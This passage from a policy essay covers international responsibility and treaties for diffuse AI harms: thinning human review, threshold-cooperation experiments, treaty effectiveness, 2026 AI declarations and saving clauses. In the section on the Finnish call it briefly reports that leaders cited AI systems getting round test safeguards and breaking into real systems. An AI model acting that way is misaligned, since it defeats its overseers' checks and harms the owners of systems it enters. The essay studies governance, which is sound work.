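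Judges could find that the state had acted wrongfully without settling causation, which would matter only for compensation. Suppose the systems wrongly refuse 1,000 applicants, and careful reviewers would have caught 80% of such errors. About 800 of those people would have received their money under the old arrangements, but it may be impossible to say which 800. To award compensation, judges would have to decide whether an 80% chance that an applicant would have been paid makes the link between the state's conduct and the loss "sufficiently direct and certain".

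The last test is whether there is a known threshold. The duty requires "effective" review but does not specify how much, and the date of the breach depends heavily on the answer:

| Share of decisions that people must review | Approval that breaks the duty | When it happens |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% | 9th | First year |
| At least 40% | 25th | Third year |
| At least 10% | 37th | Fourth year |

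After the fortieth approval, a court could find a breach without choosing between these figures, because no human review is left under any of them. Finding a breach would be much harder if the government had stopped at the twentieth approval, when people still reviewed half the decisions.

If Article 15 applied and the duty had been in force throughout, the breach would date from the first approval under all three figures. The minister who signed that approval may not have known that 39 more would follow. Backdating the breach would be less unfair to a government than to the Frankfurt publican, because a government can keep count of its own approvals.

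A court may also be unable to find a breach of a duty to prevent an outcome until that outcome has occurred. In a case between Bosnia and Serbia, the ICJ held that a state breaches its duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, even though the state must act as soon as it learns of a serious risk. If judges read a duty to prevent the loss of human review in the same way, nobody could establish a breach while some effective review remained. A treaty could avoid this by requiring specific steps, such as a yearly assessment of the combined effect of all approvals. A government that skipped the assessment would be in breach in the first year.

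So the claim against the government would probably fail at the first step, because there is no clear primary obligation. A treaty that set one out would fix that, and attribution and the series would then be fairly easy to establish. The threshold would still be a problem unless the loss were complete.

### Firms in ten other countries

The claim about the other ten states would fail at an earlier step. A private firm's conduct is not normally attributed to the state where it operates, so those states would be responsible only if they neglected a duty to regulate the firms. Each state's neglect would be a separate omission, and a court could not combine the ten omissions with the 40 approvals into one composite act.

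The limit is justified because, without it, a country could be held responsible for choices it could not control. Suppose eleven countries with equal numbers of welfare decisions had to keep human review for 40% of the combined total. If ten kept 30% each and the eleventh kept 90%, the overall share would be about 35%. If a court treated the shortfall as a single wrong by all eleven, the eleventh country would be responsible for the other ten's choices. Some of the countries might also never have accepted the duty, and a treaty cannot bind a state without its consent.

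The climate opinion suggests a way around this without stretching Article 15. Suppose 200 firms in one of the ten countries each handle 0.5% of its claims, and all of them stop reviewing decisions properly. Under the *Delimitis* test, each firm could say that its contribution was insignificant, but a government with a duty of due diligence over all of them could not, because together they handle all the country's claims. It would have to explain why it had not set rules, checked whether firms followed them or added up the results.

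This would still not address harms that cross borders, to which one country may contribute only a small share. For greenhouse gases, the ICJ could rely on figures for each state's emissions. A claimant in an AI case would need comparable figures on how many decisions people still review effectively in each country, and offices that record only signatures can't supply them.

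## Whether states can agree on harms without a clear threshold

A court could hold a state responsible for letting human review disappear only if the state had accepted a duty to keep it. Governments may hesitate to accept such a duty when nobody can tell them how much review is enough. Researchers have studied a similar problem in climate change experiments, in which people pay to prevent a shared loss, sometimes without knowing how much is needed.

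### Paying to prevent a shared loss

In an experiment by Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), each member of a six-person group received €40. In each of ten rounds, players could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing the rest, depending on the version of the game.

If everyone paid a fair share of €20, each player kept €20. If nobody paid, each would keep an average of €4 at the highest risk, €20 at the middle one and €36 at the lowest. Only the highest risk gave groups a clear financial reason to pay. Even then, only about half of them reached the target, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later study that repeated the game.

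Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested what happens when players, unlike Milinski's, don't know the target. In their game, each of ten players could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought earned every player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost €15. Players could announce non-binding proposals and pledges beforehand.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did little harm to cooperation, but uncertainty about the number of chips required destroyed it. In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, varied how much players knew about that number. The results depended on whether an expensive chip was worth its €1 price to the person who bought it:

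| Chips required | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05 if it completes the total | 80% |
| Somewhere from 145 to 155 | About €1.55 | 40% |
| Somewhere from 140 to 160 | About €0.80 | None |
| Somewhere from 135 to 165 | About €0.55 | None |
| Somewhere from 100 to 200 | About €0.20 | None |

In the game, a chip costs €1 and earns each of the ten players €0.05. If the threshold could lie anywhere in a range of 100 chips, one more chip also lowers each player's risk of losing €15 by about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15. The group gains about €2 from the chip, so it would do better if everyone bought more, but the buyer gains only about €0.20 and has no financial reason to buy it. Once the range is narrower than about 16 chips, each player has a financial reason to buy more.

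### Replications with repeated decisions

Governments negotiate repeatedly and learn more as they go. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tested a version closer to this with 240 students and staff at an Australian university. Groups of six played ten rounds with $40 each, and players lost 90% of their remaining money if the group paid too little. Some groups received an unexpected warning halfway through that narrowed the possible range of the threshold:

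| What groups knew about the threshold | Total that would have earned the group most | Average total paid | Average chance of avoiding the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $120 | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 | $107 | $101 | 42% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $156 | $109 | 38% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $132 | $124 | 61% |

The narrower warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Its apparent effect on the chance of avoiding the loss could have been due to luck, since there were only ten groups of each kind.

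The groups behind the 42% were accepting a risk that was expensive to remove, and their members were not simply leaving the cost to one another. To be certain of safety, those groups would have had to pay in all $240 they owned, and they paid close to the amount that maximised their expected earnings. The groups with the wider warning are better evidence of a failure to cooperate. If everyone in them had paid $26, each could have kept $14 for certain. They paid about $18 each instead, and on average could expect to keep only about $9.

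Many diffuse harms may have no threshold at all, which could be worse for cooperation than an uncertain one. Barrett and Dannenberg compared "gradual" climate change with climate change that becomes "dangerous" beyond an unknown threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues report that groups cooperated more when there was a threshold. Cooperation may not require a sharp cut-off, though. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) presents a mathematical model in which cooperation depends on the whole curve relating a group's effort to its risk. A harm that gets much worse over a fairly narrow range might therefore give states enough reason to act.

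### How far students stand for states

The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* reports Milinski's argument that these games correctly represent the basic interaction at climate summits. Their arithmetic also applies to governments, because a country has little selfish reason to make an effort that hardly changes its own risk.

The success rates are much less informative about states. The players were spending small sums that researchers gave them, whereas ministers spend taxpayers' money and may lose office over it. Most games also gave the players equal wealth and no way to punish one another, but states differ greatly in wealth and can restrict trade with countries that do not cooperate.

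Communication can also help. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, groups did better when players could express their feelings and expectations, even when the players came from different cultures, although committed free riders ignored what others said.

Players in the threshold games usually knew the odds, but states negotiating over AI risks would not. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* summarises experiments that compared known odds with completely unknown ones. Groups did better with known odds in some experiments, while others showed no significant difference.

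### What treaties have achieved

Steven Hoffman and colleagues published the first systematic review of treaties' measured effects in 2022. They found 224 quantitative studies, about 82 of which gave enough detail to combine. Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?* gives the number of treaties analysed as 53. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* reports that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. The review found that treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security had no measurable effect on average.

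Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies, was the only treaty design feature that seemed to help. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference.

This is a reason for caution about any new AI treaty, whether it concerns engineered viruses or lost jobs. But an average can hide successes such as the Montreal Protocol, and few of the studies could show what would have happened without the treaty. The finding on enforcement may also be partly a selection effect, because governments accept penalties more readily when they already intend to comply.

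States can agree to act on a cumulative harm without agreeing on a threshold, as they did with tobacco. Tobacco is a close parallel to diffuse AI harm because its damage comes from billions of lawful sales. The World Health Organization's members adopted a tobacco convention in 2003, and 181 countries had joined by 2019. The convention sets no number of cigarettes above which a country is considered in danger. Instead, it promotes measures such as higher taxes, smoke-free public places, health warnings and advertising bans.

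Researchers dispute whether the convention reduced smoking. Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, studied 71 countries that accounted for over 95% of the world's cigarette consumption. Consumption was already falling, and it fell no faster after 2003. Compared with what their model predicted, adults in high-income countries smoked over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year, while those in low- and middle-income countries smoked over 500 more.

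Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, reached a more favourable conclusion for 170 countries, excluding China. They looked at smokers under 25 and at people who quit between the ages of 45 and 59, the groups in which they expected a treaty's effects to be clearest. Both studies could be right, since a fall in the number of young smokers might take years to affect total sales, and Hoffman and colleagues' data end in 2015.

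The evidence that the convention changed national laws is stronger. An expert group concluded in *Impact assessment of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* that it had made a major contribution to these laws, especially in poorer countries that previously had few controls. The convention also helped Uruguay defend its tobacco rules against a legal challenge, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

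In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a shared goal of keeping warming well below 2°C and trying for 1.5°C. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that science has not identified 2°C as the point where danger begins, so governments agreed on a number without knowing the true threshold. But each country chooses its own pledge, and together the pledges fall short of the goal.

The same gap appeared in the experiments when players were very unsure of the threshold. They pledged less than they proposed and paid less than they pledged. When they knew the threshold, all three amounts were nearly the same. The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. Projections of future warming have fallen since the agreement was adopted in 2015, but solar power and batteries have also become much cheaper, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement is due to the agreement.

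### Four conditions for an agreement on AI

These cases suggest four conditions that help states reach an effective agreement on a diffuse harm: governments can measure the harm, they agree on a danger point, they can tell who has broken the agreement, and each state gains when others restrain themselves. Tobacco shows that a harm does not have to meet all four, but each one it fails makes an effective agreement harder.

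| Harm | Measurable | Agreed danger point | Breach can be attributed | Gain from others' restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gases | Yes | A shared goal, but an uncertain threshold | Yes, if countries have fixed limits | Large |
| Smoking | Yes | No | Yes, if a country lacks the agreed laws | Small, since most benefits are domestic |
| Joint failure through one supplier | Fairly well | No, but each country could calculate its own | Yes, from contracts | Large where economies are closely linked |
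| Joint failure through shared errors | Only with detailed test results | No | Rarely | Moderate |
| Thinning oversight | Yes, if offices plant errors | No | Yes within government, less so in firms | Small for welfare offices, larger for banks |
| Gradual disempowerment | Only in part | No | Rarely | Large where competition drives it |

Dependence on one supplier comes closest to meeting the conditions. A country can estimate how many hospitals or payment systems it could manage without for a day, which gives it something like a known threshold. That number will differ between countries, so a treaty might require each country to calculate its own and keep fewer than that number dependent on any one supplier. If two countries' banks lend heavily to each other, each country also has a reason to want the other's banks to have a backup supplier.

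**Thinning oversight** resembles smoking in that most of the damage from careless welfare decisions falls on a country's own residents, so a government can benefit from better review whatever its neighbours do. An international agreement could still help, as the tobacco convention did, by giving ministries a list of tested measures and support against companies that oppose them. Acting alone is riskier with banks and call centres, because a country that requires strict review could lose business to one that doesn't.

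Gradual disempowerment fails most of the conditions. Governments can measure labour's share of income, but not people's overall influence over culture or the state. Even if a threshold exists, one country's rules would hardly change the chance of crossing it, so each government would lose more from its own rules than it gained. People who want states to act on this harm would probably have to point to domestic benefits, such as keeping officials who can do their jobs without AI.

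### Where experts agree and differ

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that each of 24 AI risks would, within five years, cause a catastrophe such as more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or a worldwide collapse of democracy.

The experts took several slow harms seriously. On average, they gave AI-driven concentration of power an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carried on as usual, and 11% if they took practical, cost-effective precautions. The estimate for inequality and unemployment was also 11% with precautions. For AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, the estimates were 21% without precautions and 12% with them. Given these figures, it would be hard to justify leaving slow harms out of a treaty on the grounds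 that experts think them minor.

The experts mostly agreed that AI users and the public are most vulnerable, and that developers of general-purpose AI and governments are most responsible for acting. They disagreed much more about how likely the worst outcomes are, including for concentration of power, where there is no historical record to go by.

The experts also disagreed about who is primarily responsible for a loss of human agency. One named the user, and another named developers of general-purpose AI. Saeri and colleagues consider such disagreements largely a matter of values, which more data would not settle.

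Overreliance on AI came eighth among the experts' main concerns but twentieth for severity. The severity scale may explain part of this gap, because deaths and financial losses are easier to imagine from an attack than from a gradual change in society.

An international agreement would need wider support than the survey can show. Of the experts who gave their region, 79% were from North America or Europe, 8% from Asia and about 1% from Africa. The survey also had no questions about which remedies would work, so two experts who feared a loss of human agency might have wanted opposite policies.

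### Indicators, incident reports and a scientific panel

States that cannot agree on limits could still agree to share information. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, recommends sustained monitoring and early adjustment for harms that build up slowly, and says such effects are already accumulating in employment and education. But none of its five areas for joint action is specifically about jobs or education. The five are safety evaluations, verification, incident reporting, the governance of agents and open models, and help for countries with less capacity.

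**Shared indicators** would be the most useful of these weaker options for addressing the thinning of oversight and disempowerment. Governments could agree to use the same methods to measure and publish the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, or how well officials do a task without AI, without first agreeing on an acceptable level. If the figures later showed that reviewers missed far more errors once they handled more than a certain number of cases, negotiators could consider that number as a possible limit.

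Incident reports suit joint failures better, because people notice outages. If suppliers had to explain their outages to a common body, that body could check whether failures at different companies had the same cause. But when the World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries, it found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for sharing reports of incidents and near misses.

**A scientific panel** could make national figures comparable and say where the evidence is weak. The UN General Assembly created one for AI in 2025. It probably could not find a precise danger point for human influence. Even for carbon dioxide, which scientists can physically measure, a well-known estimate of the safe limit in the atmosphere ranged from 350 to 550 parts per million, or about 22% either side of the middle. In Hurlstone and colleagues' experiment, a range of 10% either side helped cooperation,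 but a range of 30% either side did little to help.

There is little evidence that sharing information changes what governments do. The treaty review found that transparency rules had no measurable effect. Four years after WHO members adopted a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers, most of the officials and experts interviewed for *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* said the code had led to no significant policy change in their countries. These options are worth having mainly because a stronger agreement would need the information.

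The treaty review offers one reason to think that even weak agreements might matter. Studies found larger effects around the time countries signed a treaty than later. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating may change how governments behave. But governments may also sign when they are already changing their policies, which could produce the same timing.

### What would make a stronger agreement possible

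If there is no natural threshold that states fear crossing, they can still encourage cooperation by penalizing those that don't cooperate. Hurlstone and colleagues cite the Montreal Protocol, which threatened to restrict trade with countries that did not join.

In the earlier example, two countries both dropped a rule on human review that was worth 2 a year to each, because a country that kept it could lose 4 in business to a rival without it. Suppose that any country with the rule restricts trade with a country that lacks it, costing the country without the rule 3. Dropping the rule while the other country keeps it then brings only 1 (4 in business minus the penalty of 3), which is less than the 2 gained by keeping it. But if the other country has already dropped the rule, keeping it alone still means a loss of 2. The countries therefore need to adopt the rule together, which a treaty could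 arrange by taking effect only once enough of them had joined.

The penalty would work only if governments could tell whether another country's banks really reviewed their decisions, and could agree on a test that none could use as an excuse to shut out foreign competitors. This would be easier for backup suppliers than for the quality of human judgement, because inspectors can check backup suppliers from contracts and drills.

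A small group of countries might also find it easier to start than the whole United Nations would. In the treaty review, treaties seemed to have smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because the terms were weakened to satisfy everyone. A few countries whose banks depend on the same AI suppliers could agree to test the banks' backups together and limit market access for banks that refused to take part. They could do this without agreeing on how much human influence a society should keep.

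## Whether leaving a harm off the list marks it as acceptable

If states ban only what they can all accept, an AI treaty will probably cover engineered pathogens and leave out lost jobs and careless review. Critics of red lines expect people to take such an omission as approval. That charge combines three claims, and each needs different evidence:

- **Legal permission.** No rule forbids the conduct. Lawyers can check this by reading the treaty and every other law that applies.
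- **Official tolerance.** Governments considered the harm and judged it acceptable. The evidence would be a statement to that effect, or a record of negotiators rejecting a proposal because they thought the harm was minor.
- **Practical acceptance.** Officials, companies or the public treat the harm as fine. Researchers would have to show that scrutiny fell, or that the conduct spread, because of the omission.

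Leaving a harm out of a treaty does not even make it legal. If a treaty left out hiring, an employer whose AI system rejected applicants because of their race would still break discrimination law in many countries. The default is looser between states, where lawyers often cite the 1927 *Lotus* judgment for the principle that a state may do anything international law does not forbid.

A law can still permit conduct without approving of it. In 2010 the International Court of Justice advised that Kosovo's declaration of independence had broken no rule of international law. Judge Bruno Simma criticised the Court for treating the absence of a prohibition as settling the question. He pointed out that the law can be deliberately neutral, and that conduct it does not prohibit may range from barely tolerable to desirable.

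### Nuclear weapons and the International Criminal Court

Governments have argued before about what an omission means. When they drafted the statute of the International Criminal Court in 1998, they made it a war crime to use poison, poisonous gases and expanding bullets, but could not agree to include nuclear weapons. India's delegate complained that the statute therefore implied that using nuclear weapons was not a war crime.

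Other governments disagreed about what the omission meant. When France ratified the statute, it declared that the article on war crimes dealt only with conventional weapons. New Zealand declared that limiting the article in that way would be inconsistent with humanitarian law.

The negotiators discussed nuclear weapons at length and left them off the list because they could not agree, not because they all judged the weapons acceptable. Efforts to ban them continued, and 122 states voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, although no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

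### What the declarations of autumn 2026 cover

Governments issued three declarations on AI risk between September and November 2026. None of them is a list of bans, so a harm that is missing from them has not been left off a list of red lines. They do show which harms leaders chose to raise and what they proposed to do:

| Declaration | Main requests or commitments | Diffuse harms that its text or its backers raised |
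|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September | Tests before release, shared incident reports, and possibly an international institution | Unequal access to AI's benefits |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Tests for dangerous capabilities and shared warnings about serious incidents | None in these two commitments |
| Bridgetown Call, 23 November | Talks on a framework for managing AI risks, and investment in poorer countries' AI capacity | Concentrated power, inequality, and dependence on fragile digital systems |

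The President of the Republic of Finland published the first of these, signed by leaders of about 20 countries and the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the United States, China, the United Kingdom and India were among the countries that had not signed by 22 September. The signed text does not mention job losses, persuasion or systems that fail together.

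The leaders wrote that AI must remain under "human direction, oversight and control", which could apply to the weakening of oversight. But the cases they cited were AI systems that got round test safeguards and broke into real systems. They also wanted states to meet when AI crosses capability thresholds. A welfare office could weaken oversight without AI crossing any such threshold, by giving each official ten times as many claims to approve.

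*Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) describes the Paris commitments as concerning the most powerful models. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (allAfrica, 2026) reports a message from President Macron saying that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by late November. Macron wanted market access to depend on agreement with the principles. That would put pressure on developers to test their models, but testing a model would not reveal that firms had stopped hiring trainees.

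The speakers in Bridgetown, Barbados, went furthest in addressing diffuse harms. António Guterres called AI "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind", from governments to a few companies and individuals. He also said that recent outages had exposed the weakness of the digital systems the world depends on. But the measures he proposed were mostly about models: common tests, safeguards, transparency, and independent evaluation, with help for countries to carry them out. None would limit a company's market share. Xinhua reported that the summit also appealed for investment in the Global South, which might reduce dependence on foreign suppliers in the long run.

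Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed when asked whether governments should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a company's models in an emergency, and said the switch should be a condition of sale. This would give a small state some legal control over its supplier, but the state could use that control only if its hospitals and banks could manage without the models.

Guterres clearly did not think the transfer of power was tolerable, although the proposed framework contained no direct remedy for it. So if leaders named a harm but proposed no measure against it, that is poor evidence that they tolerated it. They may have had no remedy they could agree on.

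Supporters of red lines have not declared other harms acceptable. The Global Call for AI Red Lines warns of mass unemployment but does not suggest banning it. Two of its signatories, Mary Robinson and Juan Manuel Santos, belong to The Elders, a group of former leaders who want AI safety to include social, political and economic effects. At a UN meeting in July, Guterres listed red lines as one of four priorities, along with safety, capacity and transparency, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

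A single text can also combine bans with warnings about slower harms. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a declaration circulated by the campaign group Ekō, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely. It also warns that companies are replacing people in most jobs and decision-making roles, and that this concentrates power. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others accepted ten principles that promise a "human-centred approach". Such broad wording might cover almost any diffuse harm, but companies would largely decide for themselves what it requires.

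### What twenty jurisdictions prohibit

National rules are a better guide to what is legally permitted. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and 19 other jurisdictions that matter to AI governance but have no frontier developer of their own. It records which of them have rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reports, and which have none.

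Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22% of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU required developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated. The prohibitions addressed uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities. Schwab and colleagues conclude that enforcement has to wait for harm. That could take a long time when the harm is diffuse, because an inspector enforcing a ban on a use has to find someone who broke it.

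None of the reporting rules provides for adding up related incidents that each fall below the reporting threshold, and this gap matters even more for such harms. Suppose hospitals must report any fault that affects 1,000 patients, and an error in a shared model affects 100 patients at each of 40 hospitals. The error harms 4,000 people, and no hospital has to report it. Schwab and colleagues also found no duty to report near misses. They note that an earlier comparison of Californian and EU law found the same gaps, so the problem also exists in places with frontier developers.

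These findings do not show that anyone approves of the unreported harms. About four-fifths of the authorities in the study had mandates older than general-purpose AI, and many duties applied to AI through laws written for other purposes. A rule on combined incidents may be missing simply because the people who wrote the older laws had no reason to think of one.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

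OpenAI is a rare example of an organisation that took a harm off its list and explained why. Its Preparedness Framework sets out which dangerous capabilities staff must measure before they release a model. The first version, from December 2023, had four tracked categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced them with three: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

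OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its new criteria. A tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe and new. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm also had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A slow loss of independent judgement could affect a whole country and still not meet this last criterion, unless somebody could show that it was impossible to remedy.

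Journalists took the change as a downgrade. *Fortune* reported that OpenAI no longer considered mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through other measures, including the Model Spec (its public description of how its models should behave), restrictions on using its products for political campaigns and lobbying, and investigations of influence operations. It added that many problems with AI persuasion need society-wide solutions.

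On paper, OpenAI left persuasion to other rules, which is different from judging it tolerable. But the change affected what the company published. In its February 2025 report on GPT-4.5, OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk "medium". Its report on o3 two months later, under the new framework, had no persuasion rating. Outsiders lost a rating they could have compared across models. Rules on political use do not replace it, because they restrict what customers do rather than measure what a model can do.

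This is some direct evidence that removing a harm from a list can reduce one kind of attention to it. But it comes from a single company, and a harm that was once on the list may differ from one that never was. Attention also didn't fall everywhere, since the large persuasion experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and by Chen, Kalla and Le, came out after OpenAI's change. The lost rating was based on tests of short exchanges, so it would have revealed little about the slow, hidden influence that Velez and colleagues studied over eight weeks.

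### How an omission could change behaviour

An official decision can change what people think others accept. *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage on Social Norms and Personal Attitudes* (Margaret Tankard and Elizabeth Levy Paluck, 2017) found that Americans saw more public support for same-sex marriage after the Court's 2015 ruling, although their own views did not change. Leaving a harm out of a treaty would probably have a weaker effect, because people hear about a ruling but few know what a treaty omits.

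Sellers can draw attention to what a ban leaves out. Before 2016, British law banned most recreational drugs by naming them or their chemical families, and shops sold new variants as "legal highs". Health officials repeatedly warned buyers that legal did not mean safe. AI companies could similarly advertise that their products cross no red line. The Global Call describes red lines as a way to prevent severe risks while "safe innovation" continues, and a company might claim that anything outside the bans counts as safe innovation.

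The main rival explanation is that people neglected diffuse harms before any list existed. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complained about the neglect of structural risks in 2019, six years before the Global Call. The middle powers' reporting rules also do not cover combined incidents. No international agreement on red lines exists, so one cannot have caused either problem. Harms without a culprit or a date are hard to report and campaign on, with or without a treaty.

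Both explanations could be partly right, since a treaty might prolong neglect it did not start. Researchers could separate them by comparing countries that join a treaty with similar countries that do not. Suppose labour ministries in the countries that join cut their studies of AI and jobs from 20 a year to 12, while ministries in the other countries cut theirs from 20 to 17. Three of the eight lost studies would probably have disappeared anyway, and the treaty might account for the other five. If both groups made the same cut, the omission probably did not cause it.

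Researchers can't study how an international list affects regulators until states adopt one. But the EU's bans have applied since February 2025, so researchers could check whether regulators there spent less time on practices that the bans leave out. They could also show people a draft treaty, tell a randomly chosen half that it omits job losses, and ask everyone how acceptable those losses are.

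### A clause for what the list leaves out

Treaty drafters have a standard way to keep an omission from being read as permission. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, governments could not agree whether civilians who took up arms against an occupying army were lawful fighters. The Russian delegate Friedrich Martens proposed a declaration that became part of the convention's preamble. Under this Martens clause, people in cases the rules do not cover are still protected by principles of international law drawn from custom, "the laws of humanity" and the public conscience. The governments added that they did not intend to leave such cases to the "arbitrary judgment" of military commanders.

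Later treaties on the conduct of war repeat the clause, but lawyers disagree about its legal effect. Some think a weapon can be unlawful solely because it violates principles of humanity and public conscience, while others think the clause only preserves existing duties. When the ICJ considered nuclear weapons in 1996, it called the clause an effective way to deal with rapid changes in military technology, but it could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Human Rights Watch relied on the clause in *Heed the Call* (2018) to argue against weapons that choose their own targets. In Bridgetown in 2026, Guterres was still asking for a ban on these weapons.

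An AI treaty could include a sentence such as this:

> No party may treat the absence of a prohibition in this agreement as evidence that an AI practice is acceptable. Every party keeps its existing duties to prevent harm, including harm that builds up from many lawful acts.

If a treaty stated that leaving a harm off its list does not mark the harm as acceptable, a company would have a weaker case against a national rule on human review on the grounds that the treaty did not require such review. The statement would also make it harder for a government to claim later that the negotiators had considered job losses and accepted them.

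The clause would preserve only a state's existing duties, which may be few for many diffuse AI harms. It would not create a duty to keep human review, give any inspector more powers or set a limit on a total. General principles also offer less to fall back on here than in war, where armies already have detailed duties to spare civilians.

A saving clause is also unlikely to reduce practical acceptance much, because an official deciding how to spend next year's budget will probably never read it. Negotiators could do more by attaching a public list of harms they considered but did not ban, giving the reason for each omission and naming a body that must report on each harm every few years. The reasons would show whether governments considered a harm minor, a matter for national policy or too hard to define. Some governments would refuse to put their reasons in writing, and negotiating the list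 could take as long as negotiating the bans.
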